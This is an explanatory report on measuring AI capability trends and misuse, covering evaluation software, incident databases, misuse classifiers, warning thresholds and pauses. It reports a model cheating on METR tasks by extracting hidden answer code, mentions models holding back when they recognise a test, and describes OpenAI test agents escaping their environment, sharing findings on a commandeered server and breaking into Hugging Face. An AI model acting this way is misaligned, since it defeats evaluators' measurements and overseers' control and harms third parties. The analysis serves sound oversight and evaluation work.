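METR measured how much software affects results when it replaced its own testing system, Vivaria, with one from the UK's AI Security Institute. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models did significantly better on the tasks in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold suited them. The differences almost disappeared on the revised set of tasks, so this is evidence of a modest effect. But both systems came from experienced evaluators, and neither was an all-out attempt to get the most from an old model.

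Upgrades of this kind can also look like progress in AI. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that the research group significantly improved its scaffold for one programming test in February 2026. Two equally good models could then get different scores if one was tested in January and the other in March.

More computing time can allow more attempts. A model with a 10% chance of completing a task has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The extra attempts help if the user can tell when one has worked, as hackers often can because they see whether they got into the system.

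Extra attempts help only with tasks that the model sometimes completes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it ten times would help a great deal with the mixed group but not with the tasks it always failed, though a better scaffold might help with those.

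An early score therefore tends to understate later danger. The same model may fall just short of a threshold at release and pass it a year later, when users have better tools. This matters most for models with public weights, because the developer cannot withdraw them.

### Training for what the test measures

AI developers have strong reasons to improve the abilities that prominent tests measure, and some abilities are easier to train than others. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. Most of METR's original tasks had answers a computer could check, so even real progress on them can exaggerate a model's general ability.

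The November update tested this by adding work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities.

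Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents' work inside the companies. He found that time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long on benchmarks as in OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as in Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because he inferred the benchmark horizons from Epoch's index instead of using METR's direct measurements, and some of the tasks employees gave their agents may have been impossible. But these problems alone would be unlikely to explain such a large gap, and it is consistent with METR's earlier finding that agents do worse on messy tasks.

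A few tasks can strongly affect the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a model's horizon rises sharply if it gets some of the longest tasks right, whether by luck or by overfitting. Much of Opus 4.6's advantage over Opus 4.5 on METR's public tasks came from four AI research problems, where success rates rose from 0–50% to 86–100%. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 40% shorter. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was unusually good at this type of problem in general, so the most likely explanation is that a real but narrow skill inflated its horizon, which is meant to measure broad ability.

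Models can also learn to pass the test without doing the task. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as successes overstates the model's ability, while counting them all as failures may understate it, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating.

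The direction of a benchmark's error depends on which danger it is meant to warn about. Training a model on programming problems may make a programming benchmark overstate how well the model can run a research project, where success is hard to define. The benchmark is much less likely to overstate how well the model can break into a computer, because that is also a programming task with a checkable result.

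Models can also recognise a test and behave differently than in ordinary use. If they hold back, a dangerous ability looks smaller than it is.

### Testing old models again

Search data drifted in a similar way when Google changed its search page, but AI evaluators have a check that flu researchers lacked. Google could apply a new formula to old searches, but it could not find out how people in 2008 would have searched with the 2012 page. Evaluators can give a new test to an AI model years after its release, using the same weights. Because the model is unchanged, any difference from its old result must come from changes in the test or the software around it, or from chance.

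METR did this in January 2026, when METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its set, removed 15 and revised 53. It then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. These are six of the results, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
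| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 26 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 61 times as long on the new ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, so AI progress looked faster even though the two estimates used mostly the same models. METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If it had tested only new models on the new tasks, readers of the chart could have mistaken part of this change for a real acceleration.

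METR also ran five models on the old tasks in both testing systems, which let it separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. Most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, with a relatively small share from the software.

Developers can't retest an old model on new tasks once it is no longer available. METR had published time horizons for 33 models but remeasured only 14, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It tested one early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks just before the model was retired, using the old software because the new system was not yet in place. Testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold, so METR would have been comparing different tools as well as different tasks.

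METR therefore combined the old estimates for those three models with the new ones. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, the same as before, but this is only partly reassuring because the earliest points on the two charts are identical. Developers could prevent such gaps by keeping retired models available to evaluators. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights.

Rerunning an old model also cannot show whether a newer one was trained on the answers. If a benchmark appeared after GPT-4's training ended but before GPT-5's began, GPT-5 may have memorized some of the answers, while GPT-4 could not have. For a fair comparison, evaluators need questions that neither model was trained on.

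## Can incident reports and usage monitoring show whether AI misuse is rising?

Incident reports and usage monitoring show what kinds of AI misuse exist, but neither yet reliably shows whether misuse is becoming more common. Public incident counts depend heavily on what journalists cover. AI developers can see much more because they can scan their customers' conversations, but dangerous conversations are so rare that most alarms are false. Developers' published reports on misuse mostly describe selected cases.

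### What an incident count measures

A count of recorded incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a type of AI system 10 million times in a year, one use in 10,000 does harm, and 5% of those harms reach a database. That makes 1,000 harms and 50 records. The next year, use triples, harm per use halves, and growing press interest brings 10% of harms into the database. There are now 1,500 harms and 150 records. The number of records has tripled, although each use is half as likely to do harm and total harms have risen by only 50%.

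*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two large public databases that try to record AI incidents of every kind. The AI Incident Database, which held 1,460 incidents when the team counted, relies on volunteers to send articles and human editors to check them. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort news stories and held 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm.

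A harm reaches either database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI played a part and makes it public. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking user is therefore much more likely to be recorded than a credit-scoring program that quietly penalises certain postcodes.

Collection methods also affect the counts. In the AI Incident Database, 123 named people sent in 84% of the submissions, so the total could change if a few of them submitted more or stopped. The OECD monitor groups articles about the same event only if they appear within about four days of one another, so coverage of a lawsuit months later can count as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

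### Press reports against California's crash records

Self-driving cars are a rare case where press-based counts can be checked against better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report every collision to the state within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those collision reports with the AI Incident Database over 85 months ending in February 2025, though it gives the starting date as January 2019, which would make only 74 months. In a given month, the database recorded between zero and four incidents, and the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

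The correlation between the two series was 0.123, so either one accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was not statistically significant. Late reporting is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the mismatch.

The team also sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". Using the same rules, the two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

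κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

When the operator Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its collision reports to the state, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. A program that looks for sudden shifts found this drop in the state records but not in the press-based AI Incident Database.

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. The press-based series apparently included crashes of Teslas supervised by a human driver and a few crashes outside California. It also contained so few incidents a month that random variation would keep the correlation low even if journalists covered a constant share of crashes. Still, the monthly press count was almost useless for judging whether crashes were increasing.

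Abraham and colleagues did better by reading the incident reports. They used the companies and places involved to identify Waymo's arrival in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. But they already knew the industry's history, so this did not test whether experts could spot such changes as they happen. All three events also changed the number of cars on the road rather than how dangerous each car was.

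### The deepfake surge and its supposed cause

No official body counts deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. When Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, their proxy for exposure was therefore the number of stars (public bookmarks) that eight open-source deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved each star's weight every 24 months and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity.

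The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues link the jump to the mainstream release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but the tools came too late to explain it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates Roop's code repository to 28 May 2023, 14 months after the jump, and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023.

The date of the jump is uncertain. In one set of checks, it came in September 2021 with a 24-month half-life for the stars, the half-life used in the main analysis, and in February 2022 with half-lives of 6 and 12 months. When the team divided the series into five periods instead of three, the main jump came in January 2023. That date fits the raw counts better, since they stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023.

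Both adjustments can also hide real harm. Roop and FaceFusion are among the tools whose stars make up the exposure measure, so when they became popular, the measured risk fell unless incidents rose as fast. People may also search for "deepfake" because there are more deepfakes, in which case adjusting for searches removes some of the increase it is supposed to reveal. Google took a similar risk when it scaled down surges in flu searches that coincided with news coverage.

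The database recorded far more deepfake incidents after 2022 than before. In the last eight months it recorded 13.2 a month, the highest rate of the five periods, yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Readers could conclude that the problem was at its worst or back to normal, depending on which measure they prefer. Forecasts also disagreed, with three methods fitted to the same counts projecting 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year.

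### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid these problems by asking a narrower question and accepting that it may have no answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a precise *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harmful event to count and over what period. "Is AI fraud rising?" becomes "Among US residents who encounter online investment scams that use deepfakes, how many lose money each year?"
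2. Estimate total harm in two consecutive periods. An official count is best, followed by a combination of proxies and then experts' judgement. Incident databases supply a minimum, since the true number of harms should be at least as high as the number on record.
3. Estimate exposure for the same periods in the same way, and divide harm by exposure.
4. Classify the result, or abstain. Analysts should abstain if experts cannot agree or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

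There are four possible classifications:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating: keep watching | Escalating: act urgently |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still at risk |

The method works best for self-driving cars, because US companies must report certain crashes to a federal agency. Reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.5, which counts as mitigating.

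The 2025 mileage is partly a guess, because it depends on Waymo's share of the industry. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two estimates of that share, 49% and 68%. Using 49% alone would give roughly 4.4 crashes per million miles, and 68% alone would give roughly 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of estimate doesn't change the direction of the trend.

The result of their main example is less certain. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in an estimated 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of conversations with harmful replies therefore rose by two-thirds, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing for uncertainty in each estimate, the method gives a 59% probability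 to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to no clear answer.

The estimate of millions of harmful replies is the number of conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's own tests. Dividing that estimate by exposure cancels out the number of conversations, so the fall from 60% to 33% is just the improvement OpenAI reported, applied to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also ran those tests on especially difficult conversations, so the estimate is probably too high.

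The method mostly fails to classify deliberate misuse. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify AI-assisted breaches at large financial firms. In the data they used, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300, and nobody records how many attacks fail. They also left deepfake investment scams unclassified. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but only the 2025 report had a dedicated section on AI, and most victims probably never complain.

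Unlike car companies, which have to report their mileage, criminals do not report how many scams they attempt. A rise in successful scams could therefore mean that each attempt has become more convincing or that there are more attempts. More convincing fakes call for better ways to verify who is speaking, while a larger number of crude ones calls for blocking more of them.

### A billion conversations and a million false alarms

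AI developers can look for misuse without waiting for a journalist to report it, and they know how many conversations their services handle. Many use *misuse classifiers*, programs that scan conversations for signs of dangerous use. Suppose a company's users have a billion conversations, of which one in a million is dangerous. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and passes 99.9% of the harmless ones.

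Of the 1,000 dangerous conversations, it flags 990. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000, or about a million. As with rare outbreaks, nearly all the alarms are false. A second check that catches 90% of dangerous conversations and passes 99% of harmless ones makes an enormous difference, provided that its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's:

| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
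|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After the second check | 891 | about 10,000 | 8% |

If staff spend ten minutes on each alarm, the second check reduces their work from about 167,000 hours to 1,800, but the system misses 109 dangerous conversations instead of 10.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a two-stage design of this kind. The first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A language model that takes more compute to run then examines the conversations where the probe's result is least certain.

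As with BioWatch's tests, two stages can make the same mistakes. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer security, warns that this tends to happen when both stages use the same family of models with different instructions. Suppose 5% of the million false alarms come from crime novelists and security teachers whose conversations both stages wrongly flag. About 59,500 false alarms would then pass the second check instead of 10,000, and only 1.5% of the remaining alarms would be real.

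Real classifiers may be much less accurate than the one in this example. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that checks text for harmful content and found that it wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts. At that rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce 13 million false alarms. The harmless texts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. The false-alarm rate for original Ukrainian texts was 4.3%, though the difference probably came from the particular texts rather than the language.

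*SITO* estimates that even if one text in 100 were harmful, only 18–36% of flags would be correct in three of the six categories tested, including bullying and the recruitment of people to move stolen money. The other three categories had no false alarms, but each had fewer than 120 harmless English texts, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.2%. A tester would need about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

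False alarms also make trends hard to see. If dangerous conversations doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, total alarms would rise by only 0.1% after the first check and 8% after the second. But an update that lowered the first classifier's specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% would double the number of alarms with no change in misuse, much as a change to Google's search page could raise flu estimates without any more people falling ill. A count of cases that staff have investigated and confirmed is a better measure, as long as the company keeps investigating the same share of alarms.

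### Selected cases in developers' threat reports

The confirmed cases that developers publish are valuable evidence of how people misuse AI. For example, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The accounts also used ChatGPT to write code that automated their social media logins. An outside observer probably could not have pieced this together.

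The reports are much weaker evidence of how much misuse there is. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) announced that the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That total can only go up, and it depends on how hard the company looked as well as how many networks existed. One investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources among the ways the company finds suspicious activity, so better cooperation between companies would uncover more cases even if misuse stayed the same.

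Anthropic's largest published set of cases has a similar weakness. In June 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year and concluded that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. It chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about them. Longer, more elaborate operations probably leave more detail, so the sample may make attackers look more sophisticated on average than they are. This bias could create an apparent trend only if the selection changed during the year.

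Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven types of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, only one case involved the most capable Claude models, the Fable and Mythos classes. In that case, the misuse was copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Safeguards on the strongest models may be working, but those models may also have had fewer users and less time to attract criminals, or their misuse may be harder to detect. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how many users the models had and estimate how many cases Anthropic misses.

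No single developer can see all misuse, either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers often combine several platforms and sometimes several AI models. If one company's bans drive attackers to a competitor, or to a model they can run on their own computers, its count of misuse cases may fall while total misuse rises.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, as DW reports. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

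O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered contacting the police. The company did so only after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

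Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites press reports that about a dozen employees had reviewed the account and some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a law firm campaigning on the case, so its account is not neutral, but OpenAI's letter confirms the central facts. The classifier correctly flagged the account, and human reviewers took the warning seriously enough to ban the user. The process failed at the last step because the company required evidence of an imminent attack before contacting the police.

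OpenAI has since loosened that requirement, because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have been able to recheck older bans against them before the attack, but she mentions no such review.

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

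OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police, and British Columbia sued the company in California, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). By the end of October, OpenAI was challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

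### When should a company call the police?

In hindsight, a referral to the police in June 2025 looks obviously right, though it is unclear whether it would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, but there may have been little they could lawfully do. Like other past disasters, the case is also a poor basis for setting a general threshold, because nobody hears about similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone.

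Deciding when to refer banned accounts to the police would require figures like these, which are invented. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company refers 100 accounts to the police, including two of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 1,000, including six. The looser rule identifies four more attackers, but the company also refers 896 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 224 for each additional attacker.

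That trade-off might be worthwhile if the police respond with a phone call or a visit from someone trained in mental health. It would be much worse if they send armed officers to the homes of frightened teenagers. In a statement quoted by Edelson, OpenAI itself said that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. O'Leary's letter gives no figures for how many users the company refers or how many referrals prove unfounded, so outsiders cannot measure the two risks against each other.

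Monitoring intrudes on users' privacy even when it doesn't lead to a police visit. To find the few dangerous users, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, and its staff may read thousands of harmless ones that the classifiers flag, many of which will concern the worst moments of people's lives. If users expect the company to report them to the police, some who are suicidal or angry may stop talking to the chatbot, including people it could have referred to sources of help. Those who are planning violence may move to a service that doesn't monitor them.

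The case for a looser rule is still strong when several trained reviewers agree that a person may be dangerous and only the timing is unclear. The company has already read the conversations by then, so most of the privacy is already lost, and a missed warning can lead to many deaths. The case is much weaker for accounts that only a classifier has flagged, because almost all of those alarms would be false.

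Because OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police, the number of reports could double next year even if no more users are planning violence than before.

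## What should happen when a warning threshold is crossed on uncertain evidence?

A company or government can be right to act on a warning that will probably prove false. Meteorologists use a simple rule, the cost-loss model, to work out when. Suppose a response costs C whether or not the danger is real, and averts a loss of L if it is. Without a response, the expected loss is the probability of harm, p, multiplied by L. Acting is therefore worthwhile when:

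p × L > C, or p > C / L

If a response costs $1 and would prevent a loss of $1,000, it is right to respond whenever the probability of the loss exceeds 0.1%. At a probability of 1%, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false, but responding to all 100 would cost $100 and prevent, on average, one loss of $1,000. A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that responding was wrong.

The simple rule assumes that the response works perfectly and that a false alarm costs nothing beyond the response itself. A fuller version is:

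p × e × L > C + H + (1 − p) × K

- e is the share of the loss that the response prevents.
- H is the harm that the response itself does.
- K is the credibility lost in a false alarm, measured by how much less people will do about the next warning.

Suppose the response prevents half the loss but does 4 units of harm, and a false alarm adds 5 more through lost credibility. The probability needed to justify acting then rises from 0.1% to about 2%, but about 98 in 100 alarms at that probability would still be false.

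Both versions treat the decision as a single choice between acting and doing nothing, but officials can often take a small step first and decide on the larger one when they know more. The US government failed to do this in 1976, and its response is the best-known example of a costly reaction to a false alarm in public health.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of flu, and laboratories found a swine flu virus in him and about a dozen other soldiers. Blood tests later suggested that the virus had infected some 230 people on the base. Experts thought it resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed more than half a million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a $135 million plan to vaccinate the whole country.

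Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and several states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no sign that the vaccine was responsible. When millions of older people receive an injection, some will die within days by coincidence, but officials had done little to prepare the public for this.

The feared pandemic never came. The programme ended on 16 December, after about 45 million people had been vaccinated, because doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 in all. About 6% of the vaccinated patients with the syndrome died, which implies some 27 deaths from the extra cases. In 2003 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded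 that the evidence favoured a causal link with the vaccine.

In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), written for the next administration, the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg criticised experts' overconfidence in theories based on thin evidence. They also thought officials should have decided separately whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it, and settled in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. David Sencer, who ran the CDC in 1976, and his colleague Donald Millar defended the programme 30 years later. They argued that flu could have spread faster than officials could distribute a stored vaccine, and that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake.

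The cost-loss rule supports Sencer's decision to order the vaccine in March. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people, and vaccination would save half of them. The expected benefit was 1,000 lives. But the virus did not reappear over the summer, even in the southern hemisphere, where it was flu season. If the chance had fallen to 0.02% by October, the expected benefit was only ten lives, probably fewer than the vaccine killed. Officials did not yet know about the Guillain-Barré risk, but they knew the case for vaccinating had weakened, and their plan had no point at which to reconsider.

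### Anthropic's precaution and its abandoned pause

In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards required at that threshold. These included classifiers that check users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. The decision was sound under the cost-loss rule whether or not the model was dangerous, because the burden was manageable and Anthropic could have relaxed the safeguards if better evidence had shown that they were unnecessary.

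A pause costs a company much more. Anthropic's policy had implied that it would stop developing and releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable. In February 2026 it removed that commitment and gave three main reasons:

- Its tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold (the "zone of ambiguity"), so it could not make a strong case for other companies and governments to act too.
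- US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and federal action on AI safety was slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that security capable of stopping the most skilled state hackers was "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

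The cost-loss rule is designed for uncertain evidence, so uncertainty about a threshold does not by itself justify dropping a pause. A better argument for dropping it is that competitors may not pause. If four companies are about to release equally dangerous models and only one holds back, it may prevent a quarter of the expected harm or less. When e, the share of expected harm that a pause prevents, is 0.25, the probability needed to justify the pause is four times as high as it would be if all four companies stopped. This assumes that the other three would release their models whether or not the first one paused.

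Williams and Freund, two researchers at the governance institute GovAI, question that assumption in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think a pause would have been a credible signal of serious risk and might have prompted others to act. They expect Anthropic to be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks now that the commitment is gone, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also report that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because it let a conditional promise appear binding. A footnote in the old policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

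Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view the new policy more favourably. They would rather Anthropic say honestly what it will do than make a promise it would probably break, and they welcome the new risk reports, in which Anthropic has to explain why it went ahead with a model. But Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and they doubt that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would cause as much public reaction as breaking a promise to pause.

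### Moving a threshold after a model reaches it

When a model reaches one of Google's alert thresholds, the company starts an inquiry rather than a pause, so it breaks no promise if it then moves the threshold. Its rules allow this when the danger still looks distant and the risk acceptable.

In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous at a test score of 80. Scores rise by 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart, so the alert is set 20 points lower, at 60. Suppose a model scores 62, and a new laboratory trial then shows that even models scoring 80 give beginners little practical help. Evaluators therefore raise their estimate of the danger level to 95. Moving the alert to 75 is sound recalibration, because it corrects a mistake about what the score means and keeps the 20-point buffer.

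Suppose there is no such trial, and the company raises the alert to 70 because its staff feel that a model scoring 62 is harmless. They may be right about that model, but the next one could score 69 without setting off the alert and pass 80 less than three months later, before the next assessment. If the company raises the alert each time a model reaches it, the threshold will never lead to a response.

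Before moving a threshold that a model has crossed, a company can ask whether it would have made the same change on the same evidence if no model had reached the threshold. The CDC sets its flu baseline with a fixed formula, so nobody can raise it in January just because too many people are ill. Google has no such formula, and a company with a launch planned has an obvious reason to find the risk acceptable. The company could remove much of that temptation by carrying out the original response for the model that crossed the threshold and applying the new threshold only to later models.

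Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of change Google had made. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI researcher, points out that the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google aims to inform governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public, but that would not cover an alert that Google resolved by moving the threshold.

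### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for the answers elsewhere and turned an internal software server into a message board where they shared what they found.

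The scale was large. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents attacked the company directly and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that the company had several chances to stop them:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
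| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July alert do not know how significant this is |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff trace the activity to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the server | Staff rebuild the server and block the known flaws, and testing resumes on 7 July |
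| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual use of the server's credentials | Staff begin stopping the tests and connect them with the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, took over parts of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real signals from daily noise, detected the intrusion. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about the safety of its own data.

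The problem in June was the response to the alarm. The security tool gave a true alarm two weeks before the break-in, and staff correctly identified its source. They apparently found the explanation reassuring, although it meant that agents were already working around the limits of the test. Stopping one test run would have done little harm, so even a small chance of something worse would have justified it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a fair judgement of the staff would also depend on how many similar alerts had led to nothing serious.

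OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that some early signals should have led to earlier action. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the estimate is for an incident already known to have happened, and it doesn't show how often the monitoring would raise false alarms. The account of the missed warnings in May and June also relies mainly on OpenAI's own reporting. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

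False alarms also did some harm in this case. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Stronger safeguards like those Anthropic applied in 2025 can therefore hinder defenders, and H should include that harm.

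### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof for its most serious alerts. If staff cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This rule suits a response that causes little disruption and is easy to undo. It would work less well if alerts were so frequent that staff got into the habit of declaring them false.

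On 18 August the company announced a much larger response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The reasons were the Hugging Face intrusion and early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattack. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

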